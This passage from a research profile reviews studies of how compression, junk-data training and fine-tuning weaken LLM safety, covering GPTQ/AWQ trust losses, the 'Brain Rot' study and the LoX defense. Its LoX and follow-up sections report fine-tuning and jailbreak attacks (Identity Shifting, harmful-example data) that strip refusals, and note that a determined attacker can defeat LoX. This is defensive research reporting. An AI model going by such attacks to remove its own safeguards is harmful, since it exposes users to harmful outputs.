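At 3 bits, AWQ held up much better than GPTQ. AWQ lost about 3 points on MMLU, and its largest loss on any trust dimension was about 10 points, on fairness. GPTQ lost about 8 points on MMLU, but about 30 on out-of-distribution robustness and about 50 on toxicity. Someone who checked only MMLU would have seen a somewhat weaker model and missed the much larger losses in trustworthiness.

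The collapse probably occurred because the model could no longer follow instructions. On MT-Bench, which grades conversations from 1 to 10, the original scored 7.00 and the GPTQ versions scored 6.85 at 8 bits, 6.55 at 4 and 2.89 at 3. AWQ still scored 6.42 at 3 bits. LLaMA-2 Chat's standing instructions are to avoid toxic content, but the 3-bit GPTQ model answered 80% of the toxic prompts, compared with 10–60% for less compressed versions, which is a real change in behavior. The same failure explains some of the robustness loss, which is partly a matter of format, since the model wrote "neg" where the test required "negative".

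### Refusals, averages and calibration data

The benchmark counts an answer outside the allowed set as a refusal. Refusals count as wrong in tests of adversarial robustness, as safe in tests of privacy, and as recognition of an immoral action in tests of ethics. A model's score can therefore change because it refuses more or fewer questions, even if its judgment hasn't changed.

Fairness shows how far this can go. The test measures the equalized odds difference:

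EOD = max(|TPR₁ − TPR₂|, |FPR₁ − FPR₂|)

TPR is the share of high earners the model correctly labels as high earners, FPR is the share of low earners it wrongly labels as high earners, and 1 and 2 stand for men and women. A lower EOD is fairer. A refusal counts as a prediction of low income, so a model that refused every question would have an EOD of zero. The 8-bit GPTQ model became fairer largely by refusing over half the questions, at similar rates for both sexes. Hong and colleagues say this themselves and call such cases "fair failure". The 4-bit model is better evidence because it became fairer without refusing more questions than the original.

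The jump in ethics also holds up under this check, at least in part. In the test with excuses attached ("But it was accidental"), the 4-bit model wrongly excused fewer immoral actions even though it refused less, which should have hurt its score. In the other ethics tests, it mainly answered more questions. But the model may just have become more likely to call actions wrong. The test with excuses counts only immoral actions that the model lets pass, so a model that called everything wrong would get full marks. Hong and colleagues attribute the gain to moral knowledge that quantization brought out, but their main evidence is an example response. The gain also started from a low score and disappeared at 3 bits, so it would be too strong to conclude that quantization improves ethics.

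Some losses and gains don't show up in average scores. The overall stereotype score barely moved, but both quantization methods made the model agree with more biased statements under an ordinary, friendly system prompt, the setting in which most people use a chatbot. At low bit widths, AWQ made the model leak about 10% more personal information but improved its recognition of private topics, while GPTQ had the opposite effects. On jailbreaking (prompts that try to switch off a model's safeguards), the appendix contradicts itself about whether 3-bit quantization helps or hurts.

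GPTQ and AWQ both use a random sample of 128 calibration texts to decide how to round the weights, so results depend partly on chance. Hong and colleagues repeated the 3-bit and 4-bit runs with three different samples. With GPTQ, results for fairness, ethics and adversarial demonstrations varied by over 5 points at 4 bits and by as much as 15 at 3 bits. This variation did not show up in MMLU scores. Five points was also the paper's threshold for an acceptable loss, so small differences between 4-bit models mean little. The 22-point rise in ethics is well beyond this variation. They advised starting from a trustworthy model, preferring quantization to pruning, and running the full set of trust tests on any heavily compressed version before releasing it.

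### Follow-up studies, 2025–2026

Tests on newer models have also favored quantization over pruning. In *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness. Four-bit GPTQ left the average for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 almost unchanged, at 55.3% compared with 55.2%. Pruning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with Wanda, in the same two-of-four pattern, cut ethics from 81% to 60% and robustness from 72% to 47%. Fairness doubled from 36% to 72%, so the average fell by only 4 points. Because the pruned model was otherwise damaged, this gain is as suspect as the 8-bit fairness gain.

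Other details of the 2024 result did not hold up in Lin and colleagues' tests. They found GPTQ steadier than AWQ, the opposite of the 2024 finding, and 3-bit GPTQ lowered the scores of the two Qwen2.5 models they tried by less than 2 points. They did not test toxicity, where the 2024 collapse was worst, so their result does not show that 3-bit GPTQ is safe. Their results also suggest that on small devices, compressing a larger model works better than using one built small. A 1.5-billion-parameter model at 4 bits scored about 63%, while four models built with half a billion parameters or fewer scored 45–52%.

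Average scores can also stay stable while many individual answers change. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites work in which 5–13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong under quantization while accuracy fell by less than 2%. It also cites a study of 50 quantized models in which up to 21% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased.

The sharpest challenge concerns the measuring itself. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, split every measured change into two parts:

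Δ(measured) = Δ(true) + Δ(instrument)

A test's errors don't distort the measured effect of compression if they are the same before and after. If compression changes the errors, the results can show an effect that doesn't exist or reverse a real one. In eight models with under 2 billion parameters, 4-bit quantization cut refusals of harmful requests by 4.7 points, according to a program that looked for set phrases. After correction with human labels, the rise in harmful compliance was only 2.6 points. On one hallucination test, the effect of 4-bit quantization on a single model ranged from a gain of 9.8 points to a loss of 13.6, depending on how the same questions were scored. Decoding Compressed Trust also used set phrases to count refusals in its toxicity test. Such errors are too small to explain a 50-point drop, but they could explain many of the smaller differences.

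*Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025) found more mixed effects from low-rank compression in LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5 models. The compressed LLaMA-2 revealed less of its training data, but it revealed more of the personal details users had just typed in, unless the prompt included examples of leaking. Ethics scores fell by up to 40% when the prompt contained no examples, and two of the three compression methods made fairness noticeably worse. Resistance to misleading wording mostly improved, but it was measured as the gap between accuracy on clean and altered text, so a model that gets worse on clean text can look more robust.

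Asante and colleagues also found that fine-tuning had a much larger effect than compression. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on mathematics raised the share of immoral actions it accepted under jailbreaking prompts from 10% to 92%.

Newer models often write out long reasoning before they answer, and developers now shorten that reasoning to save money. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, measured how this affects safety. On Qwen3-8B, one training method cut the share of harmful requests handled safely from 68.8% to 58.8%, while accuracy across 29 languages rose from 65.9% to 68.2%. Telling the model to be concise, which changes no weights, lowered safety to 63%. A version that Zeng and colleagues trained with safety in mind handled 65% safely, and the same approach raised safety on another model from 71.5% to 82.2%.

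More efficient training can also leave a model fragile. In *No Free Efficiency*, Liu, Sakuma and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of image classifiers matched for accuracy and found that the ones trained more efficiently were less robust and leaked more about their training data. They then compared a standard 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with two trained with simplified reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning on film reviews, the standard model kept most of its mathematical ability, while the average mathematics score of one of the other two fell from 53.7 to 20.8. The three models differ in several ways, so the damage cannot be attributed to any single shortcut.

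These studies support the main warning from 2024, that ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to what a compressed model has lost, and extend it to Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. They do not support a fixed ranking of methods or a safe number of bits. Zeng's and Liu's teams tested models with up to 32 billion parameters.

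## Training data, safety and public statements, 2021–2026

Developers often update a finished model by training it further on new text from the web, a step called continual pre-training. There is too much of this text to check by hand. In October 2025, Wang and collaborators at UT Austin, Texas A&M and Purdue released a study of how junk text affects models trained this way.

### The "Brain Rot" study

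"Brain rot", the Oxford word of the year for 2024, is the mental decline that people blame on too much trivial online content. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examined whether language models suffer something similar. Shuo Xing of Texas A&M and Junyuan Hong of Wang's group were joint lead authors. Wang had the original idea and was the last author and one of two corresponding authors.

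The team started from a million public Twitter/X posts from 2021 to 2023 and defined junk in two ways:

- **Engagement:** junk posts are shorter than 30 tokens and have more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. Control posts are longer than 100 tokens and got no response at all.
- **Quality:** GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted the posts. Junk includes clickbait, conspiracy theories, exaggerated claims and showing off about holidays or relationships. Control posts are accurate, thoughtful or educational. On a sample of posts, the model agreed with three human raters 76% of the time.

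The engagement definition is more unusual because it ignores what a post says. Popularity was only weakly related to length or quality, so an ordinary quality filter would let through many of the posts this definition selects. Long posts that nobody responded to are rare. The team found only 1.22 million tokens of them and cut the other sets to the same size, which is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens in a model's original training.

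They trained each model on a mixture of junk and control posts, going through it three times. They then trained it on 5,000 instructions with sample answers from a public data set called Alpaca, so that it would still follow instructions, and tested it. The original model also got the Alpaca training, to keep the comparison fair. Llama 3 8B gave these results with the engagement definition:

| Test | Original | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% junk |
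|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| Common words in a long text | 91.8 | 83.7 | 83.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 52.3 |
| AdvBench risk (lower is better) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 |
| Psychopathy (lower is better) | 2.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 74.1 | 75.7 |

The reasoning test, ARC-Challenge, consists of grade-school science questions that the model answers after a prompt to think step by step. (One of the paper's tables wrongly describes ARC as visual grid puzzles, which are a different test with the same initials.) For AdvBench, GPT-4o grades how far the model complies with harmful instructions. The psychopathy score comes from a personality test in which the model chooses what to do in everyday situations.

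Reasoning got steadily worse as the share of junk rose. But the safety risk score hardly changed up to 20% junk, rose sharply between 20% and 50%, and then stayed level.

Most of the extra reasoning errors came from what Xing and colleagues call "thought-skipping". The model trained on junk got 501 science questions wrong and answered 74.8% of those without any reasoning. A model trained on short posts, whether popular or not, got 402 wrong and skipped its reasoning in only 29.8% of those. Popularity therefore made thought-skipping worse, although nobody has explained why. Length affected safety much more than popularity did. Choosing posts by length alone raised the risk score by 28.6 points over its control, compared with 6.4 for popularity alone.

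A model trained on thousands of tweets may have learned to give short answers. That probably explains much of the loss in reasoning, but not all of it. Without the step-by-step prompt, the model trained on junk still scored 41.6 on the same questions, compared with 46.2 for the control.

The damage was hard to repair. When the junk-trained model criticized its own answers, it made more mistakes. Criticism from GPT-4o-mini worked better, and after six rounds the model skipped its reasoning about as rarely as the original did, though GPT-4o-mini also supplied some of the facts and logic. Xing and colleagues then trained the model on 50,000 Alpaca examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk data. It still trailed the original by 17.3 points on reasoning, 9 on long texts and 17.4 on AdvBench.

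### Weaknesses in the evidence

The study covers four main models: Llama 3 8B, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 4B. To combine them, Xing and colleagues used a statistic called Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (junk average − control average) / spread between models

with a correction for small samples. They count anything above 0.3 as a real effect. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, so this is a low bar, and four models are too few to estimate the spread well.

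Llama 3 8B, the source of the headline numbers, was also the most sensitive of the four models. Training on the same junk data lowered reasoning scores from 88.0 to 83.5 in Qwen2.5 7B and from 90.3 to 86.4 in Qwen3 4B. Their AdvBench risk rose by 1.2 and 7.4 points, compared with 20.8 for Llama. After training only on junk, their psychopathy scores were 1.1 and 2.1 out of 100, so the psychopathy finding, the most quotable one, comes almost entirely from Llama. The control posts alone also raised Llama's score from 2.2 to 39.7.

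A larger model, Llama 3 70B, also scored lower on reasoning after training on junk data, dropping from 57.8 to 52.7 on ARC-Challenge, but the published comparison is with the original model and has no control group.

The control training also made Llama 3 8B less safe, raising its risk score from 61.4 to 68.0. With the quality definition, the control raised it to 83.8 and the junk to 84.4, so nearly all of the increase came from the extra training rather than the quality of the posts. The quality definition generally had weaker effects, and agreeableness rose under it. Pure junk lowered Llama's reasoning score from 76.6 to 67.7, but mixing in 20% control posts removed the loss.

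Two extra comparisons in the revised paper help to separate the causes:

| Extra training of Llama 3 8B | Reasoning | Long texts, all tasks | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long, ignored posts (control) | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Cleaned web text (C4) | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular posts (junk) | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

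Training on random posts caused most of the harm to safety and long-text performance that training on junk did. On those two measures, the main problem seems to be ordinary Twitter posts, and the gap between junk and control looks large partly because the control posts were unusually long. For reasoning, short, popular posts were clearly worse than random ones, but even clean web text lowered the model's score by more than 10 points, which must be a side effect of the extra training. Repetition does not explain the junk result, since the control set contained more duplicate posts (14.1%) than the junk set (5.1%).

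The damage also depends on the learning rate. With a rate one-tenth as high, the junk model scored 87.6 on long texts and the control scored 91.9. However, the model also learned less from the posts at that rate.

On the project page for the first version, *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, the control model scores 74.9 on reasoning and 77.6 on AdvBench risk, compared with 72.1 and 68.0 in the revised paper. The scores for pure junk are the same in both, so the effect on reasoning shrank and the effect on safety nearly doubled. The risk score at 20% junk fell from 91.6 to 68.6, a bigger change than the whole safety effect in the revised paper. The reasoning result changed much less between versions and deserves more weight.

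Xing and colleagues also became more careful about what they claimed. In the first version, they called data quality "a causal driver of LLM capability decay" and said they had validated their hypothesis. In the revised version, subtitled "A Pilot Study on Twitter/X", they offer "initial evidence" and limit the findings to junk from that platform and to the models tested. They leave open whether posts from Reddit or comments on short videos would have the same effect. The appendix still describes the work as a "rigorous, causal proof-of-concept".

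The press covered the first version of the study. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Just like humans, AI can get ‘brain rot’ from low-quality text*, reported the psychopathy and narcissism results for *Fortune* without quoting an outside researcher. UT Austin (2025) presented the study as a sign that a model can get worse without any change to its design or size. No formal critique seems to have been published, and the most useful evidence against the headline claim is in the team's own extra tables.

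### LoX

A few months earlier, members of the same group had worked on making safety training harder to undo. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, even when the data is harmless. *LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a fix that the developer applies once, before release, without further training. Gabriel Perin of the University of São Paulo did the work as an intern at UT Austin, and Wang and Hong were the last two authors. The paper appeared at COLM, a conference on language models.

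The method uses the low-rank idea behind GaLore. For each weight matrix, the developer:

1. Subtracts the weights before safety training from the weights after it. Call the difference ΔW.
2. Finds the k strongest directions in ΔW with a singular value decomposition and stores them as the columns of a matrix U.
3. Adds an extra helping of the part of ΔW that lies in those directions:

W(LoX) = W(base) + ΔW + α·UUᵀΔW

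Perin and colleagues chose k as the smallest number of directions that would bring the original model's safety within one percentage point of the fully trained model's. For their main model, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, six directions were enough, although its weight matrices have thousands of rows and columns. They set α to 1.25, which raised the safety part to 2.25 times its normal strength.

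They had reason to expect this to help from four versions of the model with different amounts of safety training. In all four, fine-tuning on mathematics lowered the share of the total change in the weights that lay in the strongest directions, and the versions where this share fell most also lost the most safety. Four data points are only suggestive, but the main experiment tests the idea directly by strengthening those directions.

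The main model complied with none of the harmful test requests before fine-tuning. Afterward it complied with these shares:

| Fine-tuning data | No defense | LoX | SafeInst |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 32% | 9% | 4% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 52% | 7% | 0% |
| Pure Bad (harmful examples) | 63% | 9% | 57% |
| Identity Shifting (an obedient persona) | 84.3% | 42.3% | 14% |

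SafeInst, an older defense, mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data. It did better than LoX on three of the five data sets, but it works only if the person doing the fine-tuning cooperates, which an attacker won't do. LoX barely reduced the model's usefulness, with accuracy on mathematics at 36.5%, compared with 37.1% without it.

In the Brain Rot study, Xing and colleagues tried to repair their model with Alpaca data, but the Alpaca row shows that this data made a safe model answer almost a third of harmful requests. Their failure to restore safety with more Alpaca is therefore weak evidence that the damage is permanent.

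LoX did less well elsewhere. On a LLaMA-2 with about a third as much safety training, it raised the Identity Shifting attack's success rate from 69.3% to 81.3%. On Mistral 7B, it cut compliance after Alpaca fine-tuning by only 3 points. One Mistral version produced nonsense at the usual strength, so Perin and colleagues reduced α to 0.5. Longer, more aggressive fine-tuning also made models with LoX comply with harmful requests more often. The most helpful Dolly model with LoX complied with 33% of them, while the most helpful one without LoX complied with 60%. LoX makes accidental damage much less likely, but a determined attacker can still defeat it.

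Strengthening all of ΔW, as an earlier method does, protected the model less and broke it sooner. Perin and colleagues think the weaker directions are mostly noise. They also mapped how safety varies as the weights change. Ordinary safety training left the model in a narrow safe region, while LoX moved it to a wide, flat one where small weight changes did not make it unsafe.

### Trust in the group's current work

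Wang's newest safety project concerns models that write out their reasoning. A model trained to leave sensitive information out of its answers can still include it in its reasoning. The project, "Unlearning Sensitive Knowledge in Reasoning Models: From Final Answers to Reasoning Traces", aims to remove unsafe content from both. Schmidt Sciences is funding it through its Science of Trustworthy AI program. According to UT Austin's *Wang Receives Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*, Sijia Liu of Michigan State University leads the project, with Wang and Huan Zhang of UIUC as partners. It continues the line of work that began with Forget-Me-Not and faces a similar difficulty, since a model may retain information that it no longer outputs.

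Some of Wang's students have moved further into safety. Anthropic chose Runjin Chen, second author on LoX and a core contributor to the Brain Rot study, as an AI Safety Fellow in 2025. The postdoc Jianing Zhu won a rising-star award for trustworthy AI the same year. In 2024, the group helped organize a NeurIPS competition on LLM privacy.

Trust is still a small part of what the group publishes. VITA's news log lists 57 papers accepted between January 2025 and February 2026. Judging by their short titles, only three are clearly about trust: LoX, MedHallu (on false medical statements by LLMs), and a paper on safety training with data from several models. Three more are borderline, on measuring uncertainty, formal verification and the statistics of alignment, and including them brings the share to about a tenth. About 16 papers are on images, video or 3D scenes, and most of the others are on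 efficiency, reasoning or theory. The Brain Rot study is not among the 57. Schmidt Sciences describes Wang's current focus as the foundations of generative and neurosymbolic AI.

### Public statements on AI risk

Wang made his plainest public comment on AI risk in March 2021, in the Cockrell School of Engineering interview about AutoML. The interviewer joked that machine learning models training other models sounded like the start of a film about robots taking over. Wang answered that AutoML was "nowhere near a SkyNet level of scariness", referring to the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. His reasons were that people still design the AutoML algorithms and that the technology was in its infancy, with many practical problems in the way of wide use. He was excited that handing trial and error to a machine could "drastically accelerate our research cycle".

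The second reason has become less convincing. By December 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research. But Wang was talking about AutoML as it stood in 2021, and did not predict that it would stay harmless. He was right that it would speed up research, which is also why some people now worry about it.

His later talks include one at a 2023 workshop on ethical AI and another at a 2024 event in New York on responsible AI and intellectual property. VITA's site lists the events but does not describe the content of his talks.

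In UT Austin's announcement of the Schmidt grant, Wang takes risk more seriously but describes it in engineering terms. He argues that AI increasingly makes decisions in finance, logistics and autonomous systems, and that people need to be able to check that models "do not silently fail" when conditions change or someone attacks them. Finance, the first field he lists, is also his employer's business. He does not mention AI escaping human control. He plans to combine learning with structured reasoning and formal constraints, so that people can audit and stress-test a system instead of relying only on its past performance.
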